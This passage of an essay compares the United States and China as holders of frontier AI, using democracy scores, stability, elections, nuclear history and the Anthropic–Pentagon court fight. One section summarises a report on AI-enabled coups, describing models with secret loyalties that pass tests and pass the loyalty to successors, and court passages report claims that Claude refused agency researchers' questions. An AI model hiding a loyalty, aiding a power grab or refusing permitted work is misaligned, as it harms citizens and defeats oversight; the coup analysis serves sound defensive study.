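Stelter (2026), in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*, notes that critics on the right call V-Dem "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is among its many funders. Others include the World Bank and the European Commission. A better reason to suspect partisan bias is that the American score fell during Trump's first term, recovered somewhat under Biden and fell again as Trump returned. That pattern could reflect academics' dislike of Trump, but it is also what one would expect if he weakened American democracy. The score began to slip in 2024, while Biden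 was still in office. Nord and colleagues attribute this partly to Trump's attacks on the press during the campaign and to the Washington Post's owner blocking an endorsement of Kamala Harris. A skeptic could reasonably ask why a candidate's speeches and a newspaper's decision about its own pages should lower a country's score.

However, the experts didn't mark everything down. They rated an election that Trump won as free and fair, and lowered their ratings of the courts only slightly. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) looked for the bias directly in repeated surveys of American political scientists and the public, and did not find it. Experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than those who hadn't. But if nearly all political scientists share a bias, comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

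There is also some evidence that raters favor friendly countries. In 2016 the political scientist Nils Steiner compared Freedom House's ratings with other indices and found that Freedom House had rated American allies more favorably, mostly during the Cold War. That is a reason to be careful with small differences between an ally's score and a rival's. But such bias can't explain the difference between the United States and China, because the basic facts there don't depend on expert judgment. Americans voted the ruling party out of the White House in 2020 and again in 2024, while the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without facing a national election it could lose.

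### What the weights do to the ranking

Chinese officials have long argued that people should judge a government by its results and not by whether parties compete for office. Suppose someone half agrees, and gives rights and effectiveness equal weight. The two scores first need a common scale. Adding 2.5 to the effectiveness score and dividing by 5 puts it between 0 and 1, so that America's 1.10 becomes 0.72. The five states in the table then line up like this:

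- By rights alone (V-Dem's index): Denmark, South Africa, United States, Singapore, China.
- By effectiveness alone: Singapore, Denmark, United States, China, South Africa.
- By an equal mix: Denmark (0.90), Singapore (0.66), United States (0.65), South Africa (0.52), China (0.34).

South Africa goes from second place to last and then to fourth, though nothing in South Africa has changed. The order of Singapore and the United States in the mix is nearly arbitrary, because the United States moves ahead of Singapore if rights count for 53 percent instead of 50, and no one could defend a three-point difference in the weights. China overtakes South Africa once rights count for less than about 27 percent.

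The United States scores higher than China on both measures, so it ranks higher however they are weighted. This result is stronger than any single index can give, because it holds for people who disagree completely about how much rights matter. It could change if someone added a measure on which China does better, such as the number of recent wars.

Who measures effectiveness also matters. The Chandler Good Government Index ranks 133 governments by capability. Bernama's *Asia Pacific Outpaces The World In Governance Gains, The Chandler Index Finds* (2026) lists its seven pillars, which include financial stewardship and an attractive marketplace but not elections or rights. Singapore ranks first for the fourth year in a row. The United States is 26th, five places below Britain, according to AAP's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026).

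### The part that capability plays

Denmark ranks first on V-Dem's index and fourth on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, and Norway ranks third and sixth. If good government were the only criterion for holding frontier AI, Denmark would be the obvious choice and Norway a good substitute, but nobody proposes either because neither can build the technology.

The premise that only the United States and China can develop the most advanced AI first excludes almost every well-governed state from the comparison. The scores support the remaining claim, that the United States is better governed than China. They don't show that it is governed well enough to be trusted with the most powerful technology in the world, which is a much harder standard to meet. A supporter of the American lead may answer that one of the two will hold this power anyway, so the better governed one is the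 best available choice. That answer depends on predictions about capability and timing much more than on the quality of American government.

Capability is also spread across more countries than a list of AI companies suggests. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which are partners in the chip supply chain, score 0.77, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.70 on V-Dem's index, all well above the United States. A lead for "democracies", in the form Anthropic describes, would therefore put the least democratic of the five in charge of the models. Anyone who trusts the group because its members are democracies has a good reason to want the other four to have some say over how the United States uses the models.

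### Which duties a democracy score covers

A democracy score measures the treatment of citizens better than it measures a custodian's other four duties. V-Dem's experts rate censorship, harassment of journalists, torture and political killings, so a low score is partly a record of the conduct people fear. The gap between 0.57 and 0.04 counts most in America's favor on this duty, but the drop in American freedom of expression should worry America's supporters.

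The score covers whether a government answers to its own country's institutions for how it uses the technology, but not whether it answers to other countries. If a president used AI to watch his opponents, Congress would be one of the few bodies able to find out and stop it, and the ratings for congressional oversight are among those that fell furthest.

It is a weak guide to security or control, which depend on the skill of companies and agencies. Government effectiveness may be a slightly better guide, though collecting taxes well is a different skill from protecting a model against spies. A free press does make the public more likely to hear about an accident.

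People most often read too much into the score when they use it to judge restraint abroad. Democracies have hardly ever fought wars against each other, which counts in their favor, but their conduct towards everyone else is less reassuring. The political scientist Alexander Downes, who studied wars between states since 1816, found that democracies have been at least as ready as other states to target civilians when a war drags on and casualties mount. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a clear majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. The survey can't show whether Chinese people would answer differently, but it suggests why elections protect foreigners so little. A government that answers to its voters has a reason to put its own soldiers' lives ahead of those of foreign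 civilians, who can't vote in its elections.

The United States has killed people abroad without trial both when its score on V-Dem's index was high and when it was low. *Hope in a Time of Democratic Decline*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that presidents ruled without restraint abroad long before they tried it at home, and mentions Barack Obama's drone strikes. In those years the United States scored about 0.85, close to where Norway is now. In 2025, as the score collapsed, the administration attacked boats in the Caribbean without any trial and sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) recounts. China has been near the bottom of the index for decades and has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But for most of that time it lacked the means to fight far from home, so its record may be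 a poor guide to what it would do with more power.

Non-citizens inside the country are an intermediate case, and the score reflects some of what happens to them. Nord and colleagues cite at least 32 deaths in American immigration custody in 2025 and thousands of court cases over deportations without due process. Immigrants can at least go to an American court, while someone targeted by a missile strike on a boat in the Caribbean has no chance to do so first.

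## Judging whether each state's restraints would last

A score for 2025 describes only that year's governments. A custodian would hold AI for much longer, under leaders who haven't been chosen yet, so anyone judging states also needs to know which of today's restraints are likely to last.

A country can be stable in two senses. Constitutional stability means that the rules about who governs, and within what limits, stay the same from one leader to the next. Policy stability means that the government will still do in five years what it promises today. The United States has a long record of constitutional stability but a poor recent record of policy stability. China has been less stable than its reputation for both suggests.

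### The American record

The Hindustan Times columnist trusts America because its constitution has lasted 238 years. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough measure of how much that age is worth as evidence. Someone who knows only that a system has survived n years should put its chance of surviving k more at (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). For the American constitution over the next 20 years, that gives 239/259, or 92 percent. For Communist Party rule in China, which has lasted 77 years, it gives 78/98, or 80 percent. America's chance is higher, but not by much, and the rule assumes that the coming years will resemble the past ones, which people who expect superintelligence soon think is wrong.

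The constitution came under strain after Donald Trump lost the election of November 2020. He pressed state officials and his own vice president to change the result, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters broke into the Capitol and interrupted Congress's count of the electoral votes for several hours. Congress finished the count that night, and Joe Biden took office two weeks later. The constitution held partly because individual officials refused to do what the president wanted. Georgia's Republican secretary of state would not "find" him extra votes, and Vice President Mike Pence would not throw out electoral votes. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack.

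Policy is much less steady. In 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Chip controls have changed even faster, mostly within a single presidency. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license. In July it reversed that decision, in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. By November 2026 the government was closing loopholes in the controls again.

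Carothers (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, blames political polarization for much of this "lurching". His main example is Iran. Barack Obama signed a nuclear agreement, Trump withdrew from it, Biden tried to revive it, and Trump went to war in February 2026 and then sought a new agreement himself. Allies who see these reversals stop relying on Washington. Adversaries have less reason to make concessions, because the next president may discard the deal. Carothers expects the polarization to outlast Trump.

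Whether restraints last matters a great deal for the safety-margin version of the American case. A promise to use the lead for testing, or to slow down if China does, needs to bind the next president as well as this one. An executive order can't do that. An act of Congress or a ratified treaty would do better, though a later Congress could repeal the act and Trump has shown that presidents can leave agreements.

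### The Chinese record

The Communist Party can plan far ahead because it can't be voted out of power. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and it is still pursuing that goal.

The Chinese Communist Party has lasted, but its policies have sometimes continued long after they became disasters. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, forced farmers into communes and rewarded officials for reporting harvests that didn't exist. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed fall between 15 and 45 million. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, criticized the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong in 1959. Mao dismissed him and continued it, and the famine lasted about two more years. The Cultural Revolution, a decade of purges and street violence that Mao launched in 1966, ended only when he died.

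Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, tried to prevent a return to one-man rule. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms, and senior leaders began to share power and retire on schedule. In 2018 the legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two. Xi Jinping, now 73, is in his third term as party leader and has named no successor. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. Xi had already removed several other generals.

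Succession has often gone badly in China. Mao's first heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in detention, and his second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. His third, Hua Guofeng, took over but soon lost power to Deng. The handovers of 2002 and 2012 were fairly orderly, but they relied on the habits that Xi has since dropped. Trusting China because its leaders seem cautious about AI therefore means trusting Xi's judgment, and later the judgment of whoever wins a succession contest with no settled rules.

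### Whether elections can correct a mistake

Defenders of the American system can reply that its changes of course make it safe, because voters who dislike a policy can remove the people responsible for it. The best-known evidence for this kind of argument is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no major famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. A government that faces newspapers and elections would risk losing power if it ignored mass starvation, as Mao did. But Sen also pointed out that democratic India tolerated widespread everyday hunger for decades. Elections work better against sudden, visible disasters than against slow harms, and a loss of control over AI might be gradual.

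China can correct mistakes too. After street protests in November 2022, the government dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks. But nobody could have forced Xi to drop them, and he did so at the start of winter, when many old people had not had booster shots.

Elections can correct a mistake only if voters find out about it, the vote is fair, the losers leave office, and the damage can be repaired. Voters may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, his supporters saw it as a correction, while Biden's supporters thought the revocation was the mistake.

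Superintelligence could break this process, because the party in office when it arrives could use it to stay in power permanently. The party could do this without cancelling elections, by watching its opponents, finding a legal pretext against each of them and tailoring propaganda to every voter, all faster than courts could respond. If Amodei's shorter estimate of one to two years is right, superintelligence will arrive under the present administration, whose term runs until January 2029. The danger exists with either party, since each could persuade itself that the other must never hold such power.

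The strength of the objection depends on how quickly AI advances. If AI grows more powerful over ten years, Americans will vote for president at least twice in that time and can react to what they see. If the decisive step takes a few months, it may be over before they vote. But even in the fast case, the objection shrinks the American advantage without reversing it, because China's ruling party is already entrenched.

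### The midterm elections of November 2026

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first nationwide test of the electoral check since Trump's return. Many people had expected trouble. The FBI had seized materials from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia, earlier that year, and the Justice Department had announced it would send about 1,000 monitors to polling places.

The feared interference in the 2026 midterms mostly didn't happen. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) describes a fairly normal day, with long lines in some places and a faulty ballot scanner in Westchester County, New York, though officials in New Mexico received reports of federal monitors questioning voters. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) also found small glitches and few major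 problems. As it became clear that Republicans would lose both the House and the Senate, Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

Pew Research Center surveyed 10,247 adults over the following days for *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026). Of those who voted, 83 percent said that officials ran the elections well across the country, including 97 percent of people who voted for Democrats and 63 percent of those who voted for Republicans. Losers usually trust an election less than winners do. The partisan gap was widest for mail ballots, which 94 percent of Democratic voters and only 44 percent of Republican voters trusted officials to count accurately. Surveys like this measure trust and can't show whether the count was honest, but trust affects whether the losing side gives up power.

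The midterm elections lacked one outside check because Washington did not invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The United States is a member of the OSCE, which normally observes American elections. Its election office, ODIHR (2026), publicly regretted the decision. According to ZDFheute's *US-Zwischenwahlen in den USA* (2026), this had never happened before at a midterm.

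The president who tried to overturn his 2020 defeat has now lost both chambers of Congress without a comparable fight. This is good evidence that American elections could still restrain a government in 2026. The 2028 presidential election will be a harder test, because a president can still govern after losing Congress, while a party that loses the White House hands over the army, the intelligence agencies and any AI those institutions have.

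### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

Rulers still need soldiers and officials to carry out a power grab, and it can fail if they refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, parliamentary staff blocked the doors, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within about six hours. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party jailed him and found officers who would obey. Refusal doesn't always stop a ruler, but rulers who have to expect it will attempt less.

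AI could weaken this restraint in stages. Governments would first give AI systems the routine work of reading intercepted messages, drafting orders, paying salaries and planning operations. Each change would save money, and few would look like a threat, but each would leave fewer people able to refuse. The remaining officials would then lose their bargaining power, because the work would continue even if they went on strike. Finally, a ruler with enough drones and robots might not need soldiers. This last stage depends on manufacturing and is probably further off than automating the office work.

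Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They think a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The plotters might be heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI raises the risk:

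- Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally. A head of state might insist that military AI follow his orders even when they are illegal.
- Insiders could give AI a secret loyalty. A model might behave normally in every test and still be working for the executive who had it trained. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. A company's leaders might keep a new model to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design before anyone outside knew what it could do.

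They propose safeguards against these dangers. Developers should train AI to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including the company's own executives and the government. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and security should be tight enough that even senior staff can't tamper with a model unnoticed. Several bodies that can check one another should have access to the strongest systems. Governments should write similar rules into their contracts and avoid letting any one person control a large share of military AI.

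These proposals would use AI as a restraint. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, but a model that reliably refused such orders would do so in every unit at once. But someone has to decide what the model refuses. If the company decides, its executives gain power over the government, and Davidson and colleagues count those executives among the possible plotters. If the president decides, the model may not refuse illegal orders from the president, the person it most needs to restrain.

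### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 this problem reached the American courts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human control. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two exclusions and could not directly see how the military used its models.

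In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defense, but thought today's models too unreliable to run them. He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that the law had not caught up with it, since the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

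Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", since Amodei's example is legal. But the Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier setting the limits at all.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies that might sabotage or spy on American systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

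Anthropic refused. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no defense contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explain why. The laws define the risk differently, but the judges also read the same events differently:

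| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Mattered | Did not affect the outcome |
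| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company after calling it a threat, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military installed it. By then, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

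The Washington court accepted a different worry, that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also claimed that Anthropic had said a planned operation would break its terms, although Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. Both judges in the majority were Trump appointees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented. She thought this law also required malicious intent.

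As of late November, the California order still blocked one designation and the other remained in force. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

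In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Other parts of the government have been moving the other way. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

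### Who decides in the American system

On a reading that favors the Pentagon, the system worked. Voters choose a president, the president runs the military, and an unelected private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military can't depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Anthropic won part of its case in court and stayed in business.

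Critics say the government punished Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. Seventeen former security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the appeals court that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found the reasons later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that the ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Other companies would then hesitate to insist on limits, which are among the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues want.

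The evidence about motive is mixed. The continued negotiations are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage and easier to reconcile with a fear that the model would refuse at a bad moment, but every frontier model is unpredictable to some degree. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon agreed to limits close to the ones it punished another company for demanding.

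On either reading, Congress still needs to legislate. A contract for "all lawful uses" is only as restrictive as the law, and no statute explicitly forbids the two uses in dispute. For now, the executive decides whether to pursue them. A company can refuse but faces severe punishment, and the courts take months to decide whether that punishment was legal.

### The party's hold over Chinese companies

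A similar clash in China in 2020 went very differently. In October, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Days later, regulators halted the initial public offering of his finance company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Alibaba didn't sue, and said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity".

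The party also has less visible means of control. Its charter calls for a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. State-backed funds hold "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights, in some technology companies. One fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist the intelligence services. Companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, which can check their answers to political questions. A Chinese AI company that refused to help the army with surveillance could not count on an independent court, a free press or an opposition party to take its side.

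This control has limits. Ministries and local governments often want different things. The party also needs profitable companies to keep up with the United States, which helps explain why it promised private firms stronger rights in 2025. And once a company releases a model's weights openly, nobody, including the party, can recall them.

The party's control protects China against one danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a company chief tries to seize power with a secretly loyal model, because party officials and regulators would be watching him closely. American executives face less supervision and could get further. But China is much more exposed to a takeover from the top. Its army swears loyalty to the party rather than to the state, and Xi leads both the party and the army. If he demanded AI systems that obeyed him personally, the people best placed to stop him would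 be senior party officials and generals, whose careers already depend on him.

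## Reading the record with earlier powerful technologies

How the United States and China have used powerful technologies in the past is more direct evidence of what they would do with a new one than their constitutions or party rules are. Two cases are especially useful: nuclear weapons, which the United States had to itself for four years, and mass surveillance, which both governments have practiced on a huge scale.

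### The bomb in American hands

On 6 and 9 August 1945, American planes dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of deaths by the end of the year range from 110,000 to 210,000, and most of the dead were civilians. Truman (1945), in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, called the city "an important Japanese Army base". Hiroshima did house an army headquarters, but the bomber's crew aimed at a bridge in the middle of the city.

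In an October 1945 message to Congress, President Truman said the bomb had shortened the war and saved the lives of "untold thousands" of Allied soldiers (Truman Library, 1945). Defenders of the decision add that Japan's occupation was killing many Asian civilians every month. Critics answer that Truman could have waited to see how Japan reacted to the Soviet Union's entry into the war, promised that the emperor could keep his throne, or demonstrated the bomb on empty ground, as a group of scientists in Chicago had urged in June. Historians still disagree about whether any of these would have ended the war as quickly.

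American leaders became more careful with the atomic bomb only after they had used it. Their firebombs had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March, and at first they treated the atomic bomb largely as a more powerful way of doing the same thing. On 10 August Truman forbade dropping a third bomb without his express permission. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

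On 27 October Truman gave a speech in New York's Central Park. He said that Americans regarded their possession of the bomb as a "sacred trust", that their love of peace guaranteed they would not violate it, and that they hoped the world could one day outlaw atomic weapons. The speech is one of the clearest early statements of the idea that a country can hold a terrible weapon on behalf of everyone. But a trustee normally answers to beneficiaries who can take him to court if he abuses the trust, and Truman offered the rest of the world only his assurance. In an article from that period, Time magazine found American and Soviet policy "curiously alike", and thought this made both countries dangerous to smaller nations, because each trusted its own strength more than collective security.

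### The offer to give it up

Truman tried to turn the promise into an agreement. He told Congress that foreign scientists would catch up in time, and that the alternative to international control might be a desperate arms race. He also ruled out any discussion of how to manufacture the bomb. In November he signed a declaration on atomic energy with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, and read it to reporters. The three men promised to work "without reservation" toward its aims (Truman, 1945, *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*).

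The detailed plan came in March 1946 from a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Their main scientific adviser was Robert Oppenheimer. They thought that inspection alone would fail, since a country could use the same uranium and the same plants for electricity and for bombs, and inspectors would always be trying to guess its intentions. So they proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could do only safe work, such as making isotopes for hospitals. If a government then opened its own uranium mine or seized one of the authority's plants, nobody would need to guess. The others would know it was going for a bomb and would have perhaps a year to respond. (Some proposals for shared AI projects copy this design.)

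Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added penalties to it, demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, according to the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. He also wanted to prevent countries from using their Security Council vetoes to escape punishment. *Time* reported a warm public reception, but in private many delegates thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

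The two sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, and only after each stage of international control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open itself to the new authority while America still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse a few days later. A telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), quotes Gromyko's call for a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy "existing stores" of them. Only the United States had any, so it would have to disarm first. United Nations records show that Western delegates objected for years that the Soviet ban had no effective means of enforcement, while the Soviet Union complained that the UN's atomic commission had had plenty of time to draft one. On 31 December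 1946 the Soviet Union abstained in the vote on Baruch's plan, which made the plan useless.

Hardly any other state has offered to give up a military monopoly, even on conditions, so the American offer counts in the country's favor. But the conditions would have kept America ahead until the last stage, and Truman expected to lose the monopoly eventually anyway. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

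A fairer offer would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up his either. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement. Because the Soviet Union never accepted the plan, American leaders never had to show that they would hand over their last bomb. The plan is therefore good evidence of what they were willing to propose, but only weakly indicates what they would have done.

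America's treatment of Britain is stronger evidence. British scientists had worked on the bomb, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill in writing that the two countries would keep cooperating after the war. In August 1946 Congress made it a crime to share atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Allies who expect to share in an American lead in AI could reasonably ask whether Congress would treat them better.

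### Why America did not attack

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Others, including some American officers, favored a preventive war, an attack to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power. Truman did neither. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, he refused to hand the bombs over to the armed forces, telling officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women and children. In 1950 he said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and the Air Force suspended a general who had advocated it.

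Skeptics argue that the United States under Truman held back from attacking the Soviet Union because it expected an attack to fail. It had only about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill 2.7 million people, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

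Both explanations are probably true, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered, because Truman's moral objections and his generals' calculations led to the same decision. The best evidence for real restraint comes from 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs, the Soviet Union had only a handful, and Chinese troops were killing Americans in Korea. Truman said he was considering using the bomb, but he did not use it. Still, no American president has had to decide whether to attack a rival when the United States could have won quickly and with few losses. A decisive strategic advantage in AI might give a president that choice.

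### Nuclear conduct since the monopoly ended

China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States has never made that promise. The warhead figures below are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

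| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 1945 | 1964 |
| Number of tests | 1,030 | 45 |
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,042 | 620 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,770 | about 34 |
| Promise never to use them first | No | Yes |

Both countries hurt people with their tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. American officials evacuated the islanders two days later and let them return in 1957, but the islanders left again in 1985 because they feared the contamination. In 1990 Congress apologized to Americans who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site, and the government has since paid more than $2.5 billion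 to them and to uranium miners and other workers. A tribunal awarded more than $2 billion to the Marshall Islanders, who unlike the Nevada victims couldn't vote for members of Congress, but its American funding ran out after it had paid only a small part of the awards.

China tested its bombs at Lop Nur in Xinjiang, about half of them in the open air. It continued the open-air tests until 1980, 17 years after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test only underground. It has never published a full study of the health of the people who lived nearby, many of them Uyghurs, so nobody outside the government can say how many it harmed. China ran far fewer tests and probably did less damage in total, but it has done less to find or compensate its victims.

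Accidents are just as hard to compare. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In November 1979 a training program on a warning computer convinced American officers for several minutes that hundreds of Soviet missiles were on their way. People know about these incidents because officials, journalists and courts made the documents public. Little is known about Chinese accidents, which could mean that China had few or that it kept them secret. It probably had fewer than the United States, since for decades it stored its warheads separately from its missiles, while the United States kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air.

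America has done more on arms control, partly because it had more to give up. It had about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and has since cut its stockpile by 88 percent, much of that under agreements with Moscow that let each side check the other. It led work on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has kept most countries from building a bomb, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their secret nuclear weapons programs. Its recent record is worse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which also ended the official exchange of data. Kristensen and Korda add that the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, although it pledged in 1992 not to.

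China gave Pakistan crucial help with nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. According to American officials and A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, China supplied a bomb design in the early 1980s. Khan wrote that it also sent enough enriched uranium for two bombs. China has denied helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons, but Khan's smuggling network later sold a bomb design to Libya, and some of the papers Libya gave up in 2004 were in Chinese. Pakistan now has about 170 warheads. The United States has also helped other countries, chiefly Britain, which draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. But Britain did not pass the technology on to smugglers, and the transfer to Pakistan is the worst thing either China or the United States has done to spread nuclear weapons.

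### China's promise and its expansion

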